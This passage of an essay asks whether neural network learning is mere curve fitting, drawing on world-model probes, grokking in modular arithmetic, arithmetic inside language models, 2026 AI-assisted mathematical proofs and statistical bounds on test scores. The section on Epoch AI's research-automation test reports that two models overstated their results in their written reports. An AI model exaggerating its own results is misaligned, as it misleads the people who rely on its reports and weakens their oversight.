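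Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board found by the probe has no causal role in choosing the next move. That may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, the earlier layers work out the board and the fifth and sixth mainly use it to find legal moves, so the network may already have used the board before the last layer, even if a probe can still read it there. Their results do show that reading a board from a network doesn't establish that its moves will be consistent with that board.

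### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Experiments on particular networks can't establish whether world models are necessary for general competence. Some researchers have long hoped to do without them. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an intelligent machine could simply keep responding to what it senses.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a world model. Here, a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. In the newer theorem, the environment stays the same and the goals vary.

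As in the earlier proof, an observer makes inferences from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time, and it can achieve its goal in two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a blue button and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. A perfect robot presses blue when k is 69 and red when k is 70, because the median number of openings is 70. By varying k and watching which button the robot presses, an observer learns that the probability of the door opening is about 0.7.

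Imperfect agents reveal P less exactly. If an agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals it can handle. The door goal has 201 steps, one for the button and two for each push. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. Longer goals reduce the error further, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

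The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. The new proof covers agents that choose partly at random only if they do more than half as well as the best possible agent.

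The theorem does not cover agents whose goals involve only the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer useful limits on the probabilities of different outcomes from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. It only needs to identify the action most likely to succeed, and many different sets of probabilities give the same ranking of actions. An agent with longer-term goals can also do well with little information about very rare events, because they seldom affect whether it succeeds.

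This theorem implies that an agent that can reliably achieve many long-term goals in such an environment has learned something about how that environment works. Like the earlier theorem, it does not establish how a network stores its model, and a collection of narrow rules could produce the same choices. It also doesn't apply directly to Othello-GPT or the orbit network, because they predict sequences and do not pursue goals.

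### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks both sides of the debate have a point, because networks do things that seem to require understanding but also fail in ways that seem incompatible with it. Freeborn proposes a deliberately modest definition of understanding, under which a system understands a property of a thing if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising examples, has a stable connection to the thing, and lets the system derive predictions.

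By this definition, even a small network can understand something. Freeborn trained one with 4,481 parameters on measurements at points in and around a ring-shaped surface. The surface it reconstructed had exactly one hole, like the original. No single training example contained information about holes, so the network had inferred the hole from many local measurements.

According to Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis*, current networks often have real understanding, but it is rarely unified. The quantities a network learns may not match natural variables such as mass and distance. Its ability also often comes from many pieces that each work only in limited cases, rather than from a few general principles. Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets, so a successful test on cannonballs is some evidence that the laws will work for planets. If a network handles the two with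 unrelated pieces, success with one is little evidence that it will succeed with the other.

Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar view of language models, in which compact general mechanisms exist alongside shallow rules of thumb. The hypothesis also fits the Othello units that handle one pattern each, and the chess networks that became unreliable after move 150. Its weakness is that it fits almost any mixture of success and failure. It would be much easier to test if researchers could identify the pieces inside a network and predict where it would go wrong. Singh and colleagues did this on a small scale when they switched off the units for one Othello pattern and checked which moves the network then handled worse.

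Fracturing is not inevitable either. In another of Freeborn's examples, a small network trained on a form of clock arithmetic first memorised its training examples, then much later learned a compact rule that also worked for nearly all the examples it had not been trained on.

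## Can fitting examples yield a general rule?

Freeborn's small network first memorised its training examples of clock arithmetic and much later learned a rule that also worked on unseen examples. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Tasks like this are simple enough that researchers have found the learned rule inside some of the networks and written it down.

In clock arithmetic, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 9 + 5 is 2.

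### A late jump in accuracy

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in tables for addition, division and other operations, mostly with a modulus of 97. Their best-known result is for division, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, but was nearly perfect by about step one million.

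The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11. An unseen entry therefore didn't lie between two seen ones in any useful sense. The network had to work out from the table alone how the numbers were related, a task Power and colleagues compare to a Sudoku puzzle.

The networks did not always find a general pattern. For x³ + xy² + y, they memorised the training entries but never found one within the training steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

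### The rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They then used its parameters and internal activity to work out how it added.

The network represents each number a as an angle wa on a circle, by storing the angle's cosine and sine. It combines two numbers using these identities:

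cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. For 9, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of 2. The sum wraps around without an extra step because 14 hours and 2 hours are the same direction on the clock.

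The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. In the clock example, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock face, scores −1.

With all 113 numbers on one circle, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles, and the numbers 0 to 112 go around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

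The network's loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any of these five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed all the others. Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, this is strong evidence that the network uses what the researchers found.

They also used the five frequencies to track how the method developed during training. It began to form after about 1,400 passes and grew steadily until about 9,400, while the loss on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised.

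Networks can learn multiplication in a similar way, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), by turning it into addition. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Learning this need not mean discovering logarithms. Power and colleagues had pointed out that, for a network given only unrelated symbols, multiplying non-zero numbers is the same problem as adding with a modulus one smaller, except that the symbols have different names.

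### Why networks abandon memorised answers

Training can keep changing a network after it gets every training example right. One cause is *weight decay*, a common training method that keeps pushing the parameters towards zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay favours whichever part of the network can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters.

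Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 1 unit of parameter size per example and the general method needs 1,500 units however many examples there are. Memorising then needs less than the general method for 1,000 examples but more for 3,800. With 3,800 examples, if the network learns to memorise faster than it learns the general method, it will memorise first and switch later.

Varma and colleagues predicted from this account that a network could also lose a general method it had learned. They trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training them on only a small part of it. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the other sums fell from perfect to almost zero. The remaining examples were still correct, but there were so few that memorising them was more efficient than using the general method. The threshold was the same for different strengths of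 weight decay, as they had predicted.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their best-known run. Gromov also produced grokking without it in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

Researchers still dispute the role of parameter size. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that the overall size of the parameters controls how long the jump takes, but other experiments have produced grokking while the parameters were growing. Networks may also lose the general method after learning it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that lost it after about 10 million steps without weight decay, although their training data had not changed.

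### How general is the rule?

A defender of the deflationary view can reply that late jumps are not special to deep learning. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found them in linear regression and other older methods. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, produced one in a very simple model with one weak but perfectly reliable input and several hundred irrelevant ones. The model first fitted the training labels using chance patterns in the irrelevant inputs, and only slowly came to depend on the reliable one. A late jump alone therefore does not show that a network has found an algorithm, and for modular addition the evidence that it has comes from looking inside the network.

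Older methods also do much worse than neural networks on modular addition itself. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel machines with a fixed measure of similarity need a constant fraction of the whole table to learn the operation. Networks can learn it from a far smaller fraction once training has changed their internal representations.

The more serious reply is that the table is finite and the network has learned nothing about other tables. A network trained with a modulus of 113 answers 37 to 100 + 50. With a modulus of 107 the answer is 43. A person who understood clock arithmetic would only need to be told the new modulus to work that out, but the network has no way to do so. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) took a network that had grokked addition with one modulus and trained it further on another. It learned the new sums without the usual delay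 but soon forgot the old ones.

However, something useful does carry over between moduli. In the same study, new networks trained on 20% of the table for 107 never learned to answer the rest, but they succeeded when also trained to imitate a network that had grokked with 113. The comparison with a person is also slightly unfair, because these networks received the modulus as just another unrelated symbol.

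The reply is right about other moduli, but the rule for 113 is still a rule. Nanda and colleagues reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's output with a weighted sum of five cosine terms, with weights fitted by least squares. That sum is a fitted curve, like the sums of cosines that scientists have long fitted to the tides. It is also a correct method for every entry in the table, including the 70% that the network never saw. A fitted curve can therefore also be a general rule, just as the straight line fitted to five pressure readings was very nearly the law for that pot.

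### How language models add

These small networks were trained on only one kind of sum. Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods are less tidy.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, answering problems such as 226 − 68. It found units that each respond to a simple pattern and make certain answers slightly more likely. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Several such patterns together can pick out one answer. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

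Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91% of the most important units to patterns they had defined. The model's accuracy was about 95%. Switching off the units for one pattern lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. When the model made a mistake, it was usually because the relevant heuristics contributed too little to the right answer, not because they were missing.

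Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock method in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represent a number by its position on a line, which gives its size, and by its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. In GPT-J, the middle layers combine the representations of two numbers into a representation of their sum, and later layers turn this into an answer.

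To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal activity for one of the numbers with values calculated from their formula. At best, the replacement had 86% of the effect of the original activity, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and their formula worked less well for multiplication and division.

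The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to answers ending in 8 could be detecting a position on the circle that repeats every 10, so some of the heuristics may be parts of a rough clock method. But GPT-J got only 80.5% of additions of numbers below 100 right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98%. An exact method would make no mistakes, so what these models learned is less exact than the small network's rule. The models answered without written working, and none of them is close to the best models of late 2026.

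### Longer problems

The column method of multiplication taught in schools works for numbers of any length. Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested whether language models had learned a similarly general method. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplication problems, it was almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that such models match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen before, and that errors build up as a problem needs more steps.

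Zhao and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion about written reasoning in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models to transform strings of letters step by step. The models did well on familiar kinds of problem but failed on new combinations of steps and on strings of a different length. A little further training on the new cases restored their accuracy. Like the transformer that could fit lines and waves but not their sums, these models were trained on only a few kinds of task, so the result may not hold for models trained on a wide range of text.

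Some failures on longer numbers happen because the network loses track of which digit is which. McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave each digit a label for its place in the number. Networks trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits then added 100-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. As with the convolutional networks that copied odd numbers, people who knew the structure of the problem supplied the helpful bias. But the networks still learned to add from examples, and the method they learned worked for numbers five times as long.

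Errors need not build up either, if a system checks its steps. In the earlier example of a 100-step plan with steps that are 99% reliable, trying each step three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success from 37% to 97%, provided the errors are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that used this kind of voting to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The solution takes more than a million moves. This result refutes the idea that small errors make long calculations impossible for systems built from fitted networks, but it isn't evidence that a model would find the procedure by itself, because people designed the division into steps.

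### Are sudden gains real?

Grokking resembles a jump that appears when developers compare small models with larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks on which small models scored near chance and models above a certain size did much better. Some people took these jumps as a sign that large models had acquired something ordinary fitting could not explain.

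Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model's errors on the digits are independent. As its accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that accepts only perfect answers would show a sudden gain where partial credit would show steady improvement.

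The scoring argument is convincing for many benchmarks, although someone who needs the whole answer to be right will still see a sudden gain. The argument doesn't explain grokking, where the loss on unseen sums also fell suddenly even though loss gives partial credit. Nanda and colleagues saw steady progress only when they used measures based on the method they had found inside the network.

### Programs or associations?

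Some researchers see the modular addition network as evidence that deep learning searches a space of programs. Large networks can express a wide range of computations, and training seems more likely to produce simple ones. On this view, gradient descent is a rough, practical version of *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones.

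One reply is that learning a program from examples is generalized curve fitting. A program that turns inputs into outputs is a function, and choosing a function because it matches examples is fitting. Supporters of the program view accept this but say it misses their point, which is that someone who fits a polynomial chooses a narrow family of functions in advance, whereas a deep network can learn whatever structure the data have.

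So far, the evidence supports only a weak version of the program view. The addition network learned something like a short program, but the language models learned a mixture of rough methods, and nobody has proved that gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction.

Rothschild defends associationism, an older view in psychology that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening and weakening links in response to experience. (Pearl uses the word "association" in a different sense.) In an influential theory from 1972, each experience corrects a link by a fraction of the remaining error. If the fraction is a fifth, a dog that hears a bell before each meal will expect food with a strength of 0.2 after one meal, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. Gradient descent also makes small corrections to reduce an error, and developers use it for language, images and games. Rothschild thinks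 this supports the associationists' belief that one simple, gradual method can produce many different abilities.

It also undermines a standard objection to them. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks of this kind could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild thinks this is no longer plausible. The critics assumed that a simple learning process could produce only simple associations, but Rothschild replies that what such training produces "is not itself associationist". For example, the addition network was trained entirely by small adjustments to its parameters, but it learned a method that multiplies sines and cosines.

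Rothschild's conclusion applies to human learning only if present AI systems turn out to be good models of it. Rothschild acknowledges that simple error correction works so well partly because engineers have built a lot of structure into the networks, and that, as with the orbit networks, it does not recover Newton's laws without special help.

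## What do the new mathematical proofs by AI show?

In 2026, AI systems settled a large number of mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. If language models only recombine their training text, they should not be able to do this, because nobody had written the answers down. Open problems are therefore a harder test of what fitting can produce than clock arithmetic, where the small network found a method that mathematicians already knew.

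### The results of 2026

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists the conjecture among several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. OpenAI followed in September with a 166-page proof about one formulation of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, it released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

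The most famous results came in November. Early in the month, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the result limits how much a quantum computer can gain on yes-or-no questions about random data. On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. Four days later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. According to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), the conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

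*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. AI alone produced some of the solutions, and people who relied heavily on it produced others.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. These figures suggest that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a program can sometimes do by trying many cases.

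### Old ideas and a new connection

Critics could still be right that AI only recombines existing work if the answers were already scattered through the published literature. Deciding this requires a proof that people understand. The best candidate is OpenAI's proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists began working through the proof soon after its release in October.

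Both hypotheses are about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of complex numbers whose real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin, narrowing regions along the edges of the strip. The new proof excludes them wherever the real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

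This limits how far the number of primes below x can be from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the error is at most about x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, that means an error of up to about 10²¹ under the weaker result and about 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

Most of the ideas in the proof were already known. It relies partly on techniques that the number theorists Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered, and Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had expected any such proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. According to Leech and colleagues, the new parts are a sieve (a type of counting tool in number theory) and a way to make two existing comparison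 methods compatible.

One could describe this as recombining ideas rather than stretches of text. Nobody had written down how to make the two methods compatible, so the model had to work that out and prove it. Mathematicians also reuse ideas in this way. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

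The lack of new concepts may still reflect a real limit. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports little evidence of sustained theory-building from the models he uses in his research. But an earlier result suggests that models can contribute more than connections. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had improved the best lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the centre line. The bound rose from 41.6%, according to TechSpot, to 67.2%. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

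AI proofs also don't seem to closely imitate human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that AI and human proofs cite. The citations in proofs from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs. If a model mainly reproduced the arguments in its training text, its citations should have been closer to the human ones.

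### How much of the credit belongs to search?

Computer programs that did not learn from data were helping to settle open mathematical problems decades ago. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives two examples. In 1976, Appel and Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four colour theorem. In 1996, a program called EQP searched through equations to settle a question about Robbins algebras that had been open since the 1930s. Someone who thinks deep learning is only curve fitting can therefore credit the new proofs to search, with a language model supplying guesses and a proof checker rejecting the bad ones.

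This reply is partly right. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and at each step only one of ten plausible moves works. A program that chose at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so no realistic amount of searching would help. A model that picks the right move 95% of the time gets through all 100 steps in about 0.6% of its attempts. In 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once, and a checker can pick out the attempt that worked.

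In this example, search turns a model that nearly always fails into a system that nearly always succeeds. But the search works only because the model already makes good choices at each step of a proof that nobody has written before. A checker can't make those choices, because it can confirm that a step follows from earlier ones but not that the step is useful. Critics who explain the proofs by search therefore have to grant that a fitted function can guess well on problems beyond those it was fitted to.

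In the search that led to the August result, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and then used about 60 subagents, which are separate copies of the model working on assigned tasks. Anthropic reports that in one search on the Riemann problem, each subagent had to test its argument on a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. If the argument also "proved" the hypothesis for that function, it must contain a mistake.

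Most of OpenAI's October results took much less searching. Leech and colleagues estimate that they used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which is too little for thousands of agents to have worked on each problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of the results came from a single prompt. This doesn't rule out search altogether, because a model can try and abandon many ideas within one long answer. The quasi-Riemann proof was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

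Critics can also point out that these models no longer learn only from text. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Each check adds information that no author supplied, much as an experiment adds causal information that passively collected records lack.

This reply can defend the "stochastic parrot" description, which was about models trained only to predict text. But training on checked answers is still fitting, so anyone who makes this reply has to give up the more general claim that fitting can't go beyond what people have written.

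### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. There was no paper for people to read. Torres reports that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post on the proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". He expects mathematicians to need years to distil its ideas.

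In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that releases of this kind separate solving a problem from understanding it. The paper is about OpenAI's October results, but the objection applies even better to the Riemann proof. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. Producing arguments now takes almost no effort with AI, but the attention needed to absorb them is as scarce as ever. In DeMillo and Lipton's view, people can learn from an unreadable proof only that a statement is true, so it doesn't work as a proof at all.

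They also doubt that a computer check settles even that much. A formal statement may not match what people meant. Euler's formula, for example, relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid by V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. The checker may also be faulty. In the summer of 2026, people found bugs in Lean that made it accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker also missed the errors.

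There is some reason to doubt the formal statements in the October release. Only 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. There is little reason to doubt the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it carefully. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

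Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. One of them was itself formally verified, meaning that its author had proved mathematically that it works correctly. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building it in response to the summer's bugs. People still have to trust some software, but a mistake would now have to get past several independent programs. The Riemann proof is a clear counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that, for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*".

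Their complaint about understanding is stronger, and many mathematicians share it. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners argued in a letter that solving problems is only a means to conceptual insight. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say that a proof students can't learn from has "effectively zero" usefulness. As Idrissi says, knowing that a statement is true can be very valuable even if its proof explains nothing.

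Some AI proofs have also entered the process that DeMillo and Lipton describe. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the exact formulas of OpenAI's argument and uses its conclusion to get better bounds. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), the author had an idea for another way to prove a result of this type, a model wrote the first proof, and the author improved it. Human experts have worked through the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

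If nobody understands a proof, that isn't evidence that the model found it by recombining text. DeMillo and Lipton's objection is about what the proofs are worth to mathematicians, not how the model produced them.

### A failure outside mathematics

AI did much worse on a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5, which had helped refute the Jacobian conjecture in July, achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

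One task can't establish that models do well mainly when the answer is in their training data, though critics could cite this one as evidence. The mathematical results are strong evidence against that view. The type of feedback may matter more than whether the answer is in the training data. A model can test a mathematical idea by reasoning about it, and a proof checker can determine whether a complete formal proof is valid. Each idea for a new training method needs a costly experiment, and the results can be ambiguous.

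Both models also overstated their results in their written reports. A checker would reject a mathematical proof that didn't establish its stated result, but a reader of an experimental report has to examine the data or repeat the experiment to find the exaggeration.

### Checking the proof instead of trusting the model

Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a formal proof, because anyone can check the proof line by line. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition, in which a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form A and "if A, then B". Such a list can be checked whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a random number generator.

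Some results are short enough to check by hand, such as the 216-character counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed by another polynomial map. A reader can confirm the counterexample by calculating the determinant and checking that the map sends two different points to the same point.

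The proofs are therefore strong evidence that fitted systems can find things nobody had written down, since a single valid proof is enough to show this. The failure rate doesn't affect that conclusion, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to believe a model's next answer. OpenAI's system produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems in October, or roughly 9%. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others. Willison (2026) noted that, for its ten results in August, OpenAI had given the cost of each success but not the number of failed attempts. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that mathematicians gave passing grades to answers for seven of ten problems in the First Proof test in June, but that total combined answers from four AI systems.

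Errors can also be hard to spot. Idrissi describes arguments that contain a lot of sensible mathematics and one false step, such as a theorem used where it doesn't apply. He asks other models to look for mistakes but doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because models tend to make the same errors. He warns that a system may be less reliable after an update or on a different subject, so people have to keep checking even after a long run of successes.

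For this reason, the proofs are only weak evidence about whether to trust a model's predictions where nobody can check them. The model in the 100-step example fails more than 99% of the time, but it is extremely useful with a checker. Without one, someone who asked it for a single answer would almost certainly get a wrong one and have no way to tell.

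## What does each side predict about how far a passed test can be trusted?

People who want to rely on a model's medical prediction usually have only its score on past cases, because they can't check the prediction line by line as they could a formal proof. They have to judge how far that score will carry over to new cases. Defenders and opponents of the deflationary view should judge this differently, so we can compare the two views by their predictions.

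### The guarantee that both sides accept

For new cases from the same distribution, both sides can rely on an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. If n test cases are independent draws from the distribution, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, we set this to 0.05 and solve for t. With 10,000 test cases, the result is

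t = √(ln(40)/20,000) ≈ 0.0136

so the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error. If a network gets 5% of the cases wrong, its true error is between 3.6% and 6.4%. (The limit of 6.3% calculated earlier was slightly lower because it ruled out only a higher error, not a lower one.)

The bound holds however the model works, so people can use it without first settling what the network has learned. It does assume that the developers chose the model without looking at the test results. If they train 1,000 models and keep the one with the best test score, the margin grows to 2.3 points, because the best of many scores is more likely to be lucky.

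The guarantee no longer applies when the distribution changes. Suppose a program identifies the animal correctly in every photograph taken in daytime but in none taken at night. It scores 98% on a test where 98% of the pictures were taken in daytime, but only 50% at a site where half were taken at night.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an older kind of theorem, which limits the change in accuracy to at most the distance between the test distribution and the new one. One such distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of cases. Night-time pictures made up 2% of the test distribution and 50% of the new one, so the distance is 48 points, which is exactly how far the accuracy fell. If none of the new cases could have occurred in the test, the distance is 100 points, and the theorem allows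 any accuracy.

### Three expectations about new conditions

Someone could use the straight line fitted to the pot's pressure readings to predict more readings between temperatures of 1 and 5 (new draws), a reading at 10 (a wider range of inputs), the effect of lighting a burner under the pot (an intervention), or readings from another pot with more gas in it (a new task).

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a similar distinction between two kinds of shift. In *diversity shift*, inputs come from a region that training did not cover, but the underlying process is the same. The reading at 10 is an example. In *correlation shift*, associations in the training data change or reverse. An intervention can cause this because it breaks a variable's links with its usual causes.

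People who think networks only interpolate should expect a passed test to be trustworthy only within the sampled conditions. Those who think training can find a real mechanism should expect it to be trustworthy as far as that mechanism holds. For example, the line for the pot would work at 10 but fail at temperatures low enough to turn the gas into a liquid. If Freeborn is right that a network's understanding is usually fractured, a passed test can be trusted under some conditions and not others, and someone has to find out which ones case by case.

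| Trust extends | New draws | Wider range of inputs | Intervention | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the sampled conditions | Error within Hoeffding's margin | Error grows with distance from the data | Failure if the action breaks an association the network uses | Failure unless the task closely resembles training tasks |
| As far as the learned mechanism holds | The same | Success up to the point where the mechanism stops applying | Success if the mechanism is causal | Success if the task depends on the same mechanism |
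| In patches | The same | Successes and failures that distance does not explain | Right about some actions and wrong about others | Success on some parts of the task only |

The three rows agree about new draws, so an ordinary test score can't favour any of them.

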